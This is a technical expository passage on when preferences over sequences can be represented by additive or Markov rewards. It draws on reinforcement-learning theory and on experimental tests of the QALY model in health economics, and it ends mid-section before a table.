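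Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a designer who wants constant discounting can still get it from an undiscounted sum by giving the episode a fixed chance of ending after each step. We can picture γ(G) = 2/3 in the same way, as a one-in-three chance after each good period that nothing later will count.

Under a still stronger condition, only the first and last states matter. Each step's reward is then the change in a score assigned to each state. This suits chess, where only the result counts, but not figure skating. The unfinished footbridge also fits if labor costs nothing.

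The agent conditions and the health conditions line up as follows:

| Condition added to the four axioms | u(t·h) | Nearest health condition |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 | Preferences about the future do not depend on the past |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | The same, with a limit on the weight of the future |
| Temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ | r(t) + γu(h) | Additive independence and stationarity |
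| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Additive independence and symmetry |

The match is close but not perfect, because any health state can follow any other in a health profile, whereas a robot in the lobby can't be in the basement one step later. Since so many combinations of steps are impossible, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed stronger axioms than earlier theorists of additive utility did.

Memorylessness also requires both that preferences about the future not depend on the past and that they be the same at every point in time. Health economists keep these two requirements separate. In the health formula g(past) + f(past) × V(future), V might be a different function at age 70 than at age 30. Memorylessness makes V the same function u at every point, which is a kind of stationarity. It still allows preferences about the past to depend on the future. Suppose one first step gives a reward of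 5 and halves the value of everything after it, and another gives a reward of 3 and leaves later value unchanged. The first is better if the future, before any halving, is worth less than 4, and the second is better if it is worth more.

### The limited memory in a variable discount

In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, "cumulative reward" therefore covers more than a sum of fixed values. A reward can be Markov while its weight, the product of the earlier discounts, depends on everything that came before. This product keeps only limited information about the past because it summarizes the whole trajectory so far in a single number.

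Whether an agent's reward has this memory depends on how the designer delivers it. If the designer gives the agent r and γ separately, a good period always has a reward of 0.6. If the designer first multiplies each reward by the running product of γ, the agent receives 0.6 and 0.4 in the life GG but 0 and 0.6 in the life BG, so the reward for a good second period depends on what the first period was.

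An agent that knows r and γ can choose well without tracking the product of past γ values. After two good periods, the value of every available future is multiplied by 4/9, which doesn't change which one is best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that state determines the probabilities of what comes next and the values of all policies converge as trajectories get longer.

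The memory here is too limited to account for the diner who wants Thai food only because she ate Italian last night, and the health model could not account for her either.

### The entailment counterexample

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found the same obstacle while studying which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies. A Markov reward expresses such a task if it makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse.

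Abel and colleagues give a counterexample with two states and two actions, in which a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. For example, a robot might go back and forth between two first-aid cabinets, stocking each with either bandages or burn cream, and either arrangement is fine as long as the cabinets differ. If it is optimal to put bandages in the first cabinet and cream in the second, then bandages must be a best choice at the first and cream a best choice at the second. If the opposite arrangement is also optimal, both products are best choices at both cabinets, so putting the same product in both must be optimal too. Any per-step reward that makes the two good policies optimal therefore makes the two bad ones optimal as well, which Abel and colleagues call entailment.

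*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the general rule, which the 2024 paper proves in a few lines. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if each state can be given a list of allowed actions such that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to those lists. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others then makes exactly those policies optimal. No such lists exist when a task depends on how choices in different states fit together, so no Markov reward can express that task. A Markov reward also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because all three moves would have to be allowed, and then always playing rock would be optimal too.

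Step-dependent discounts don't make a per-step reward possible in the cabinet task. Cream is better than bandages at the second cabinet if the first holds bandages, and worse if the first holds cream. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the task violates their fifth axiom, since no value of γ allows this reversal. In the two-period health example, by contrast, a good second period was always better than a bad one, and only the size of the advantage varied.

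Abel and colleagues also tested how often this happens. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets failed, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The random sets weren't anyone's goals, so the exact rates are weak evidence about real tasks. More sets passed when the acceptable policies had to score higher than the rest but no longer had to score the same as each other. If the only bad arrangement is cream in both cabinets, a designer can give cream a lower reward everywhere. Bandages in both cabinets then score highest, which may not matter.

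Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that, for a known environment, either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward found for one environment may not work in another.

### Adding history to the state

The usual fix is to add the missing part of the past to the state. If the robot's state includes what the other cabinet holds, a Markov reward of 1 for stocking something different is enough. This only doubles the number of states, from two to four. For a robot that must always move in the same direction, the state only needs to include which way it went first.

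Recording the whole past in the state takes far more computation. In the first section's planning example, with ten steps, three actions and twenty states, working backward took 600 evaluations. If moves have predictable results and the state includes all earlier actions, there are 3 action histories to consider after one step, 9 after two and 19,683 after nine, and the total rises to 88,572 evaluations. That is more than the 59,049 action sequences a planner would have to compare without working backward. Learning also becomes harder, because an agent whose state contains its whole past never returns to a state within an episode and cannot easily reuse what it learned there. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason to concentrate on Markov rewards.

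Designers can avoid most of this difficulty if they know which facts about the past matter. Those facts are obvious in the cabinet example, but less so when the goal is vague, such as being a considerate assistant over several months.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) offers an alternative that needs no history. The designer uses several reward signals and sets a minimum for the expected total of each. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always chooses cream has a discounted total of 10 uses of cream, and one that never does has 0. If the robot may not randomize, requiring a total of at least 2 and at most 8 leaves only the two good arrangements. A robot that tosses a coin at each cabinet averages 5, so it also meets this requirement, but it stocks both cabinets the same way half the time. Bowling and colleagues give an example showing that limits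 on expected totals also conflict with independence, one of the four original axioms.

### Objectives with different discount rates

A goal can also require memory when each of its parts is a perfectly ordinary discounted sum. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that can work or play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, since most of its pleasure is immediate. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits last. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

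| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent repeats this calculation tomorrow, it will again prefer to play for one more day. It will then put off work forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

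The table shows that the example breaks memorylessness. At the start, playing once and then working (3.20) beats working right away (3.00). Adding a day of play before both plans reverses the order, with 3.18 for the first and 3.20 for the second.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each objective and the combined preference all obey the four axioms, and the combined preference is indifferent whenever every objective is, then the combined value must be a weighted sum, w1V1 + w2V2. Seen from the start, the value of what remains after one step is w1γ1V1 + w2γ2V2. But an agent with a Markov reward that returns to the same state will use the original weights, w1 and w2. Today's plan remains the best plan tomorrow only if the two pairs of weights are proportional, which requires γ1 = γ2.

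The result matters for any agent that serves more than one person. Pitis mentions a household robot that works for a married couple, who have no particular reason to discount the future at the same rate. One could avoid the theorem's conclusion by deciding that one discount rate is correct and applying it to everyone, but Pitis leaves open whether such a rate exists.

The other solution is to let the weights depend on the past. Each objective's weight shrinks by its own discount factor at every step, so after one day play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Another day of play would then gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 but lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent switches to work. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective, which takes far less memory than storing its whole history.

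In this example, the agent needs to add only the date to the state, because the weights depend only on how many days have passed. On day n, counting from 0, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ and work is worth 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ. The combined objective is therefore a sum of rewards that change with the date, and it can't be written as a sum of fixed rewards. The reward is non-Markov only for an agent that doesn't know the date. If the discount factors depend on what the agent does, however, the date no longer determines the weights, and the agent has to track them.

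The repaired agent is consistent, but its preferences on the first day determine all its later choices. After ten days, the weight of play is only about 0.3% of the weight of work, and it keeps falling. Pitis doubts that later selves or generations should have to carry out the preferences of the first one. He proposes a compromise in which the influence of old weights gradually fades, so the agent gives up a little consistency to let later preferences count too.

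### Outcomes that no reward can outweigh

All the formulas so far assume continuity, the axiom that some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is as good as the middle one. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop this axiom and consider a disaster so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe option. A gamble between a good safe option and the disaster is then worse than a mediocre safe option if the disaster has any chance of happening, and better if it has none. No probability makes the two equal, so continuity fails, and no scalar reward, meaning a single number for each step, can represent the preference.

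Two numbers can represent these preferences. The agent first compares the probability of avoiding the disaster, and uses expected utility only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words this way, by the first letter and then by the second. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity lead to ordered lists of utilities, but his theorem doesn't specify how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a single disastrous outcome of this kind requires exactly two entries.

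They then add memorylessness to obtain a step-by-step formula. If p is the probability that the rest of the trajectory is safe, the second entry becomes

p × r(t) + γ(t) × (second entry for the rest)

The ordinary reward for a step thus depends on how safe the later steps are, because rewards collected before a disaster have no value.

Planning remains manageable because, as Shakerinava and colleagues prove, one policy that never randomizes is best from every starting state. This is not generally true when a designer sets limits on expected totals. The proof assumes that every entry is discounted, so it does not directly cover the safety formula, in which a disaster counts in full whenever it happens.

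A designer may not want an agent to have lexicographic preferences. Suppose one route is worth 5 points and carries a 0.10% risk of injuring somebody, and another is worth 1 point and carries a 0.09% risk. A lexicographic agent that puts safety first takes the second. A scalar reward leads to the same choice if it subtracts more than 40,000 points for an injury, since 4 points divided by a difference of 0.0001 is 40,000. If the difference in risk were a thousandth as large, the penalty would have to exceed 40 million, so no fixed penalty works in every environment. But the lexicographic agent would give up any amount of ordinary value for even a tiny reduction in risk, and real options rarely have exactly equal risks, so ordinary value would rarely affect its choices. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler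 scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

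## Experiments that test the conditions directly

To test one of these conditions, an experimenter finds the probability at which a person is indifferent between two gambles, changes something that the condition treats as irrelevant, and finds the probability again. If the condition holds, the two probabilities should match apart from errors. The experimenter doesn't need to know the person's quality weights or discount rate, because the test only compares the two probabilities with each other.

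### Finding the point of indifference

Bleichrodt and Filko used this method on generalized marginality, the condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a time-indexed sum. Their respondents imagined living another sixty years, in three periods of twenty. Each period was in one of four health states, labeled K, L, M and N. K is full health, and N combines moderate pain and anxiety with some trouble washing and doing everyday activities. A standard scoring system, the EuroQol, gives the four states weights of 1, 0.85, 0.722 and 0.551. One of the tests consisted of these two questions:

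| | With probability p | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, option A | M, M, N | M, N, N |
| Question 1, option B | K, M, N | N, N, N |
| Question 2, option A | M, K, N | M, M, N |
| Question 2, option B | K, K, N | N, M, N |

In both questions, option A gives M in the first period for certain, while option B gives either K or N. The second period is better in question 2 than in question 1, but within each question it is the same for A and B. If values add up over time, the second and third periods cancel, as in the earlier proof, so a person should name the same p in both questions. Someone who used the EuroQol weights and maximized expected utility would name 0.38, because M lies 38% of the way from N to K. The median answer to question 1 was 0.54, but this is not evidence against adding, because the students may have disliked N more than the EuroQol weights imply, or given the better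 outcome less weight than its probability.

A computer found each person's p through a series of choices, because earlier research had found that people contradict themselves less this way than when they have to name the probability. In Bleichrodt and Filko's example for question 1, p starts at 0.72 and the respondent picks B. The computer lowers p to 0.36 and she picks A. She picks A again at 0.54 and at 0.63, then B at 0.68. Her point of indifference must lie between 0.63 and 0.68, so the computer records 0.66. After each series, the computer repeated the opening choice and started over if the respondent had changed her mind, which happened 11% of the time.

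### Choices without risk

Preferential independence, the weakest of the conditions, can be tested without gambles. In *Tests of Preferential Independence in the QALY Model*, Treadwell (1998) asked 98 people to choose between thirty-year profiles with the same health in one part, and checked whether their preferences switched when that shared part changed. The condition held reliably in all 27 tests. Treadwell then ran 15 more tests that were more sensitive to violations. In their systematic review, *The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles*, Tsuchiya and Dolan (2005) count 36 successes in the 42 tests, so all six failures came from the more sensitive set.

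This is decent evidence for a weak condition, but simple choices may not reveal a large interaction. Suppose a person prefers one profile to another by 0.3 when the shared period is good, but by only 0.05 when it is poor. She makes the same choice in both cases even though her values are far from additive.

Treadwell and two colleagues later put six such choices to 67 outpatients with hepatitis C. According to Tsuchiya and Dolan, about two thirds satisfied the condition, although some explained their choices by the order of events, saying they wanted to get bad states out of the way or to have a fairly good state before death. These reasons need not violate the condition. Both favor having the bad state early, so a patient who holds both can rank the profiles the same way whether normal health or death follows. A time-indexed sum with more weight on later periods would fit her choices.

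### A coin toss that divides people

*A test of the QALY model when health varies over time* (Spencer, 2003) tested additive independence on 29 members of the public. In one test, they chose between the two coin tosses from the two-period example. One led to either the best or the worst health throughout, and the other led to either the best followed by the worst or the worst followed by the best. Both tosses give the same chances of each health state in each period, so additive independence requires indifference. Tsuchiya and Dolan report that 13 people preferred the all-or-nothing toss, 15 preferred the mixed one and only one was indifferent. Bleichrodt had expected most people to prefer the mixed toss because it guarantees some good health, but barely half did.

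Tsuchiya and Dolan point out that people with no real preference could produce about the same even split by choosing at random. However, Spencer (2000), in *Testing the Additive Independence Assumption in the QALY Model*, also asked people what they considered when choosing, and they expressed contrasting views of what each option offered. This suggests at least some of them had genuine and opposite preferences.

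Even genuine preferences here don't have to come from an interaction between periods, because unequal decision weights can produce either one.

Spencer's other test measured how much better one ending was than another after two different beginnings. For profiles with beginning x and possible endings y and z, a time-indexed sum implies that

U(x, y) − U(x, z) = V2(y) − V2(z),

so the beginning should make no difference. Since y and z fall in the same period, the person's attitude to delay makes no difference either. The working paper reports a statistically detectable difference in one of two cases. In the published version, Spencer concludes that this test rejects additive independence for individuals but that the two tests together are not conclusive.

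Bleichrodt and Filko object that both tests are valid only for people who maximize expected utility. Their concern has a precedent in the work of Jason Doctor and colleagues, who found in 2004 that, for constant health, violations of the QALY model disappeared once they allowed for departures from expected utility.

Rohde and Yu (2022) describe an experiment with money in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*. A person has an equal chance of receiving €10 or €5 on each of two dates. The two payments are always the same, always different, or decided by separate coin tosses. The chances on each date are the same in all three cases, so anyone with additive values who maximizes expected utility is indifferent among them.

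If a person maximizes expected utility, her expected utility from separate tosses must be exactly halfway between those from matching and opposite payments, even if her values are not additive. Separate tosses give each of the four possible sequences a one in four chance, which is the same as tossing a coin to decide between matching and opposite payments. So if she prefers opposite payments to separate tosses, she must also prefer separate tosses to matching payments. Most of Rohde and Yu's subjects had different attitudes to the two comparisons, which no utility function for sequences, additive or not, can explain under expected utility.

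On average the subjects disliked matching payments and liked opposite ones, though 21–31% had the reverse preference and 29–46% were neutral. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2024) also found a strong aversion to matching payments, and concluded that utility is not additive across both time and the possible outcomes of a gamble. These results apply only partly to health, because people can save money but not healthy years. Someone who can save and cares about her total has a good reason to prefer opposite payments, which always come to €15.

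### Fifty-seven students, seven tests

Generalized marginality does not depend on expected utility. Bleichrodt and Filko recruited 60 students at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, with a median age of 22, and analyzed the answers of 57. They ran three tests of generalized marginality and four of utility independence, the weaker condition that also allows a multiplicative formula.

In each test of generalized marginality, the group's median answers to the two questions were within 0.02 of each other, and no difference was close to statistically significant. Utility independence passed three of its four tests. In the other, the median fell significantly, from 0.66 to 0.54 (p = 0.008). That failure is hard to interpret because the students' answers also changed significantly (p = 0.005) when they answered an identical question a second time.

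The group result for utility independence matches that of *Tests of utility independence when health varies over time* (Spencer and Robinson, 2007). Their 155 respondents considered five periods of five years, with states ranging from normal health to death, and stated their points of indifference directly. Spencer and Robinson ran five tests, then repeated three of them in random order in case people had been copying their answers from one question to the next. The condition held in six of the eight tests. Since the two experiments differed in many ways, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. But Spencer and Robinson did not report results for individuals.

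Bleichrodt and Filko did, and their individuals look much less additive than the group. If we count a violation whenever a person's two answers differ by more than 0.13, the 57 students divide as follows:

| Number of violations | Generalized marginality (3 tests) | Utility independence (4 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | – | 0 |

Across all tests, 88 of 171 pairs of answers (51%) violated generalized marginality, and 72 of 228 (32%) violated utility independence.

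### How much error to allow

The threshold of 0.13 allows for two kinds of error. The computer stopped once the steps between probabilities were smaller than 0.05 and recorded the midpoint, so each answer could be off by up to 0.04. If two answers were off by that much in opposite directions, a perfectly consistent person's answers would differ by 0.08. Bleichrodt and Filko calculate that this would happen less than once in a thousand comparisons. With 0.08 as the threshold, only 4 students never violated generalized marginality and 19 violated it every time.

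The other 0.05 allows for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. When the students answered two of the questions again, the median change was 0.06 for one and 0.04 for the other. But some students must have changed their answers a good deal more, because the correlation between original and repeated answers was only 0.63. Some of the differences above 0.13 are therefore probably noise.

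That correlation is also a rough benchmark. If only noise made people's answers differ within a test, the two answers should correlate at around 0.63 there too. For utility independence, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, not far below that. For generalized marginality, they were 0.27, 0.30 and 0.52. So in at least two of those three tests, changing the supposedly irrelevant period seems to have affected what people wanted.

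Twelve students never violated generalized marginality, and 11 violated it in all three tests. If the 88 violations had fallen on students at random, we would expect six or seven students with none and about eight with three, so students probably did differ in how closely they followed the condition. But three noisy tests per person are too few to tell which students have additive values.

### How individual violations cancel out

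Suppose five people answer 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 to one question, and 0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80 to the other. Four of them change their answers by 0.20, but the median is 0.60 both times. Large individual violations can leave the median unchanged if about as many people move up as down.

Tsuchiya and Dolan found the same contrast across the wider literature on QALYs. Studies that reported both group and individual results generally found that the model's assumptions held much better for group averages than for individuals, and individuals' violations often went in no particular direction. Tsuchiya and Dolan consider it a matter of judgment whether the good fit for groups makes up for the poor fit for individuals.

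If the violations are only noise, averaging removes the errors and the group's answer is the better guide, but the violations may also be opposite preferences that cancel out in the average. In the two-period example, one person gave a life with one good period and one bad period a utility of 0.6 and another gave it 0.4, while both gave 1 to two good periods and 0 to two bad ones. The average utility of the mixed life is 0.5, so a sum fits the averages exactly, although it doesn't fit either person's utilities.

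A health service that had to give both people the same treatment would lose nothing by using the sum, because the all-or-nothing treatment and the mixed one both have an average value of 0.5. If each person can choose, however, the first takes the mixed treatment, worth 0.6 to her, and the second takes the all-or-nothing one, worth 0.5 to him, so the average rises to 0.55. A doctor who relied on the sum would tell both patients that the choice didn't matter. Bleichrodt and Filko therefore support QALYs for economic evaluation but advise against applying them to an individual patient without first testing that patient's preferences.

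### The dispute over the group result

In *The additive utility assumption of the QALY model revisited*, Gandjour and Gafni (2010) argued that passing the test of generalized marginality is not enough to show that utility is additive, for an individual or for a group. They also objected that a survey of students cannot support claims about a population.

Bleichrodt and Filko (2010), in *A reply to Gandjour and Gafni*, rejected the first objection as a series of mathematical mistakes. Gandjour and Gafni's counterexample used a model in which the value of a health profile also depends on the distribution of health states around it. Bleichrodt and Filko replied that such a model can fit any behavior and so predicts nothing. They also redid the derivation and found that terms Gandjour and Gafni had canceled do not cancel. Gandjour and Gafni had also claimed that additivity forces certain interaction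 coefficients to be zero. Bleichrodt and Filko gave a case with a coefficient of 1 in which the formula becomes u(a) + 2u(b) + 2u(c), which is a valid time-indexed sum.

The reply is convincing about the counterexample, but the theorem behind the test assumes that a profile has the same utility whatever gamble it came from. A patient whose dread of an uncertain future spoils her healthy years now does not meet that assumption, so passing the test would not prove that her values are additive. Bleichrodt and Filko had also acknowledged that their model cannot accommodate loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains.

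Gandjour and Gafni's objection is stronger where it concerns groups, and the reply doesn't address that part. The theorem is about one person's preferences, whereas a median summarizes a group's answers. We would expect the two medians to be equal if average utilities were additive, but other patterns of individual answers can also make them equal.

Bleichrodt and Filko defend their use of students by saying that researchers commonly test new ideas on convenience samples, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did when they introduced prospect theory, their influential account of choice under risk. Their original paper also cites comparisons in which students and the general public gave similar patterns of answers to health questions. A student sample is reasonable for a first test, and they had asked others to repeat theirs. Still, the participants were 22-year-olds imagining their health up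 to about age 82. They received €10 whatever they answered, and their choices were hypothetical.

### Mild states and shared periods

Bleichrodt and Filko used only mild and moderate health states, both because healthy students can imagine them more easily and to avoid states so bad that people might prefer a shorter life. This choice made the tests less able to detect non-additive values. If a student multiplied the EuroQol weights of the three periods instead of adding them, her answer would move only from 0.32 to 0.31 in the test shown in the table, and by 0.03 and 0.04 in the other two tests. The experiment was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a group difference of 0.08, so it could easily have missed these shifts even if every student in a group multiplied the weights.

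The same test would reveal far more with worse health. If N were bad enough to have a multiplier of 0.2 instead of 0.551, the student's answer would rise from 0.34 to 0.58. The group result is therefore good evidence against strong interactions between mild states, but it provides little evidence about severe illness.

By the same calculation, mild multiplicative values can't explain why 51% of the comparisons violated generalized marginality but only 32% violated utility independence. A student who multiplied the weights would satisfy utility independence exactly and would violate generalized marginality by at most 0.04, well below either threshold.

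Part of the explanation may be that respondents simplify the task by ignoring periods that are the same in every profile. In a test of utility independence, at least one period is identical in all four profiles. If a respondent ignores it, the two questions become the same question, and she gives the same answer whatever her real preferences are. Bleichrodt and colleagues warn that this creates artificial support for the condition in direct tests. Bleichrodt and Filko never asked the two questions of a test in a row, but they accept that some students may have used the shortcut anyway. Respondents can also use it in tests of generalized marginality, but it is harder to spot there, because they have to compare A and B column by column to see that the second period in the table is the same. Ignoring shared periods makes people look more consistent than they are, so it can't account for the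 violations.

Bleichrodt and colleagues propose a test that makes the shortcut harder to use. In a coin toss, heads leads to a life in good health and tails to a life in poorer health. The interviewer takes a few years away from the life on heads and finds out how many years she must add to the life on tails to make up for the loss. If the life on tails has to grow from 10 years to 13, she repeats the question with the same loss on heads, but starts the life on tails at 13 years. Say it must now grow to 17. Both steps make up for the same loss, so they are equally valuable to the respondent. Next, the interviewer changes the health state on tails and adjusts the loss on heads until the first step again runs from 10 to 13. Utility independence requires the second step to end at 17 again. No health state is common to all the outcomes, so respondents have nothing obvious to cross out.

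## Experiments that compare a whole health sequence with the sum of its parts

A more direct test of the QALY compares the sum with the value people put on the whole sequence. Suppose a woman's answers to time trade-off questions give one health problem a weight of 0.8 and a worse one 0.4. Five years of the first followed by five of the second should then be worth 4 + 2 = 6 healthy years. The interviewer then describes the whole ten-year sequence and asks how many healthy years would be as good. If she answers five, the sum is 20% too high.

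### Putting a value on a whole profile

Besides time trade-offs, researchers have used rating scales and standard gambles. On a rating scale, a person marks a point between death and the best health she can imagine. In a standard gamble, she chooses between a health state for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills her. If she is indifferent when the treatment has an 80% chance of success, the state has a weight of 0.8. With any of these methods, the interviewer can describe a complete profile instead of a single state.

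Abraham Mehrez and Amiram Gafni built on this in 1989 by proposing the healthy-years equivalent as a replacement for the QALY. *The Valuation of Health Outcomes Data from Clinical Trials* (Towers, 2005) describes their two-stage procedure. The interviewer first finds how likely a full healthy lifespan must be, in a gamble where the alternative is death, for the respondent to consider the gamble as good as the profile. The interviewer then asks how many healthy years for certain would be as good as that gamble, and the answer is the profile's healthy-years equivalent.

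Mehrez and Gafni argued that the gamble captures a person's attitude to risk, which a time trade-off leaves out. Critics replied that the second stage removes it. Suppose two people each consider a ten-year profile as good as 6.4 healthy years. One is neutral about risk, so she considers a 64% chance of ten healthy years equally good. The other is cautious and requires an 80% chance. He is equally cautious in the second stage, so he would accept the same 6.4 healthy years in place of his 80% gamble. The interviewer could have got the same answers without the gamble by asking both people directly for the number of healthy years.

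According to Towers, most health economists accept that the two-stage procedure is equivalent to a time trade-off, but many still like the idea of valuing whole profiles. Whole profiles are hard to use in practice because a description of one health state can fill half a page, and a lifetime may contain many states. Towers found signs that her own respondents took shortcuts to cope with them.

### Large gaps, small gaps and no gap

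In *The measurement of utility in multiphase health states*, Richardson, Hall and Salkeld (1996) asked 63 women without breast cancer to value three health states related to the disease, and also a profile that passed through all three, from best to worst, and ended in death. Tsuchiya and Dolan report that the values of the separate states added up to 30–50% more than the value the women gave the whole profile.

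Richardson and colleagues suggested that the knowledge of future death "casts a shadow over" the earlier years. If so, the interaction is real, because the same year of moderate health is worth less to a patient who knows that death is coming. Tsuchiya and Dolan point out that the women may also have been reacting to the suffering and death at the end. If they disliked only the ending, no interaction would be needed to explain their answers, since an analyst could subtract a fixed amount for dying badly without changing the value of the earlier years. Dolan argues in *A note on QALYs versus HYEs* that even a real interaction need not rule out the sum, because it may sometimes be more appropriate to value a state without regard to what follows it.

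*Holistic versus Composite Preferences for Lifetime Treatment Sequences for Type 2 Diabetes* (Mackeigan, O'Brien and Oh, 1999) found no statistically significant gap between the values patients gave whole sequences directly and the sums of the values of their parts. The study interviewed 101 people with diabetes about eight treatments and four sequences of treatments, all lasting thirty years. This is weak support for adding, because neither the sums nor the direct values agreed well with how the same patients ranked the options. Tsuchiya and Dolan suspect that the treatments differed too little for their sequence to matter. Mackeigan and colleagues limit their conclusion to treatments with minor differences in health effects.

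The gap can also go the other way. The symptoms of irritable bowel syndrome come and go, so Brazier, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *Does the whole equal the sum of the parts?*, could ask 49 patients about profiles with symptoms for more or less of the time. Reducing the time with symptoms raised a profile's value slightly less than the sum implied. Towers, who worked on that study, compares three conditions in her thesis. People tended to value irritable bowel profiles above the sum. For varicose veins there was no significant difference, and for aneurysms of the abdominal aorta, dangerous swellings of the body's main artery, the whole was consistently worth less than the sum.

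Towers also checked both methods against other evidence of her respondents' preferences. For irritable bowel syndrome, the sums matched respondents' original ranking of the profiles better than the direct values did. For aneurysms, the direct values did better on a similar check. A gap between the two therefore doesn't show that the sum is the inaccurate one.

### Fitted weights and durations

Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997), in *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, interviewed 121 pregnant women who were choosing between two tests for chromosomal abnormalities in the fetus. The women valued eight paths, each made up of a test, its result and what came afterwards, which might include a miscarriage and an effect on later fertility. They also valued the separate states along these paths. A woman's scores for the states predicted her scores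 for the paths poorly, but a regression on the state scores explained 82% or 85% of the variance in mean path ratings, depending on how the researchers anchored the scale.

This doesn't support the QALY, because the weights in a regression are fitted to the answers, whereas a QALY calculation weights each state by how long it lasts. Suppose a path consists of one month rated 0.3 and 119 months rated 0.9. Weighting by duration gives an average of 0.895. If women rate the whole path at 0.78, a regression can match that rating exactly by giving the bad month a weight of 0.2 and the other 119 months a combined weight of 0.8, although the bad month takes up less than 1% of the time.

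Tsuchiya and Dolan report that weighting by duration did not predict the women's average scores, with or without discounting at 5%. The sums tended to be too high even for a path on which health did not steadily decline, so dread of a decline cannot fully explain this.

This kind of regression still adds the states' scores, however, after multiplying each by a weight. The result for averages is therefore stronger evidence against weighting by duration than against adding. Kuppermann and colleagues suggest having a small group value both paths and states, fitting the regression to those values, and applying the fitted weights to state scores from a larger group. For decisions about an individual patient, they advise asking about the path itself.

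### Good years first or last

An experiment that Paul Krabbe and Gouke Bonsel published in 1998 shows how much these comparisons depend on the discount rate. As Tsuchiya and Dolan describe it, 104 students, most of them in medicine, compared ten years in an impaired state with ten years divided between the best and the worst health they could imagine. The best years came first in one session and last in another. Suppose a student considers the impaired state as good as seven of the best years followed by three of the worst. If she values a sequence as the sum of its years and doesn't discount later ones, she must consider three of the worst years followed by seven of the best equally good. If she does discount them, she needs somewhat more than seven of the best years when they come last.

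With a 5% discount rate for everyone, the answers matched for two thirds of the students. Most of the others wanted the sequence to end well, while a smaller group wanted the best years first. These preferences partly cancel out in the group average.

As noted earlier, date-specific weights can fit either preference without an interaction. Tsuchiya and Dolan note that more students might have passed if the analysis had used a separate discount rate for each, but that these rates may not reflect how the students really feel about delay. If negative rates are allowed, some rate will make the two numbers match for any single pair of answers, so an analyst who chose the rate to get a match would not be testing whether the parts add up to the whole.

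### How a gap can arise without an interaction

Bleichrodt and Filko criticize the method because a gap can appear even when a person's values add up exactly. One reason is that the analyst may assume the wrong discount rate. For five years at 0.9 followed by five at 0.3, someone who doesn't discount gives the decade 60% of the value of a healthy one. An analyst who discounts at 9% a year gives more weight to the good early years and gets 66%, which is about 11% too high. This error is well below the gap Richardson and colleagues found, but a longer decline would produce a larger error. Varying the rate, as they did, helps only if people discount at some constant rate, and many don't.

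People may also think differently about a whole profile than about its parts, because a long profile is hard to take in and they may simplify it in ways they would not simplify a single state. Towers recounts a similar problem in which Toronto residents were willing to pay only slightly more to preserve the fish in all the province's lakes than in a small proportion of them. Adding up separate answers for each group of lakes would give a total far higher than the answer for all of them. Few people would conclude from this that protecting the fish in one lake makes the fish in another less valuable.

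Another objection is that the standard gamble tends to produce weights that are too high. Bleichrodt and Filko argue that this bias affects the value of the whole sequence only once but affects the sum once for every part, so the sum should be higher, as it usually is.

The argument needs another assumption, because a QALY calculation also multiplies each weight by a duration. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.6 for the first five years and 0.8 for the next five, and every gamble adds 0.05 to the weight it measures. The sum is then 5 × 0.65 + 5 × 0.85 = 7.5 instead of 7. But the gamble for the whole profile gives 0.75 instead of 0.70, which over ten years is also 7.5. The biases would accumulate if the interviewer measured how much each period contributes to a whole life and added the answers. In an ordinary QALY calculation, they create a gap between the sum and the whole only if gambles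 inflate the weights of the parts more, on average, than the weight of the whole. That may happen, but the irritable bowel results don't fit this explanation well, because Brazier and colleagues used standard gambles and the sum did not come out too high.

### A healthy year with a week of illness

*A Head-to-Head Comparison of the Standard Quality-Adjusted Life Year Model* (Janssen, Birnie and Bonsel, 2021) largely avoids the problems of discounting and gambles by using time trade-offs within a single year. Eighty-two members of the public valued six conditions in two ways, each time stating how much healthy time they would give up to avoid the condition. For the standard QALY, they imagined having the condition all year, and the researchers scaled the loss down to the condition's actual duration. For the annual profile, they saw a calendar with the days of illness shaded gray and valued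 the year as a whole.

The results are easiest to compare as days of healthy life lost:

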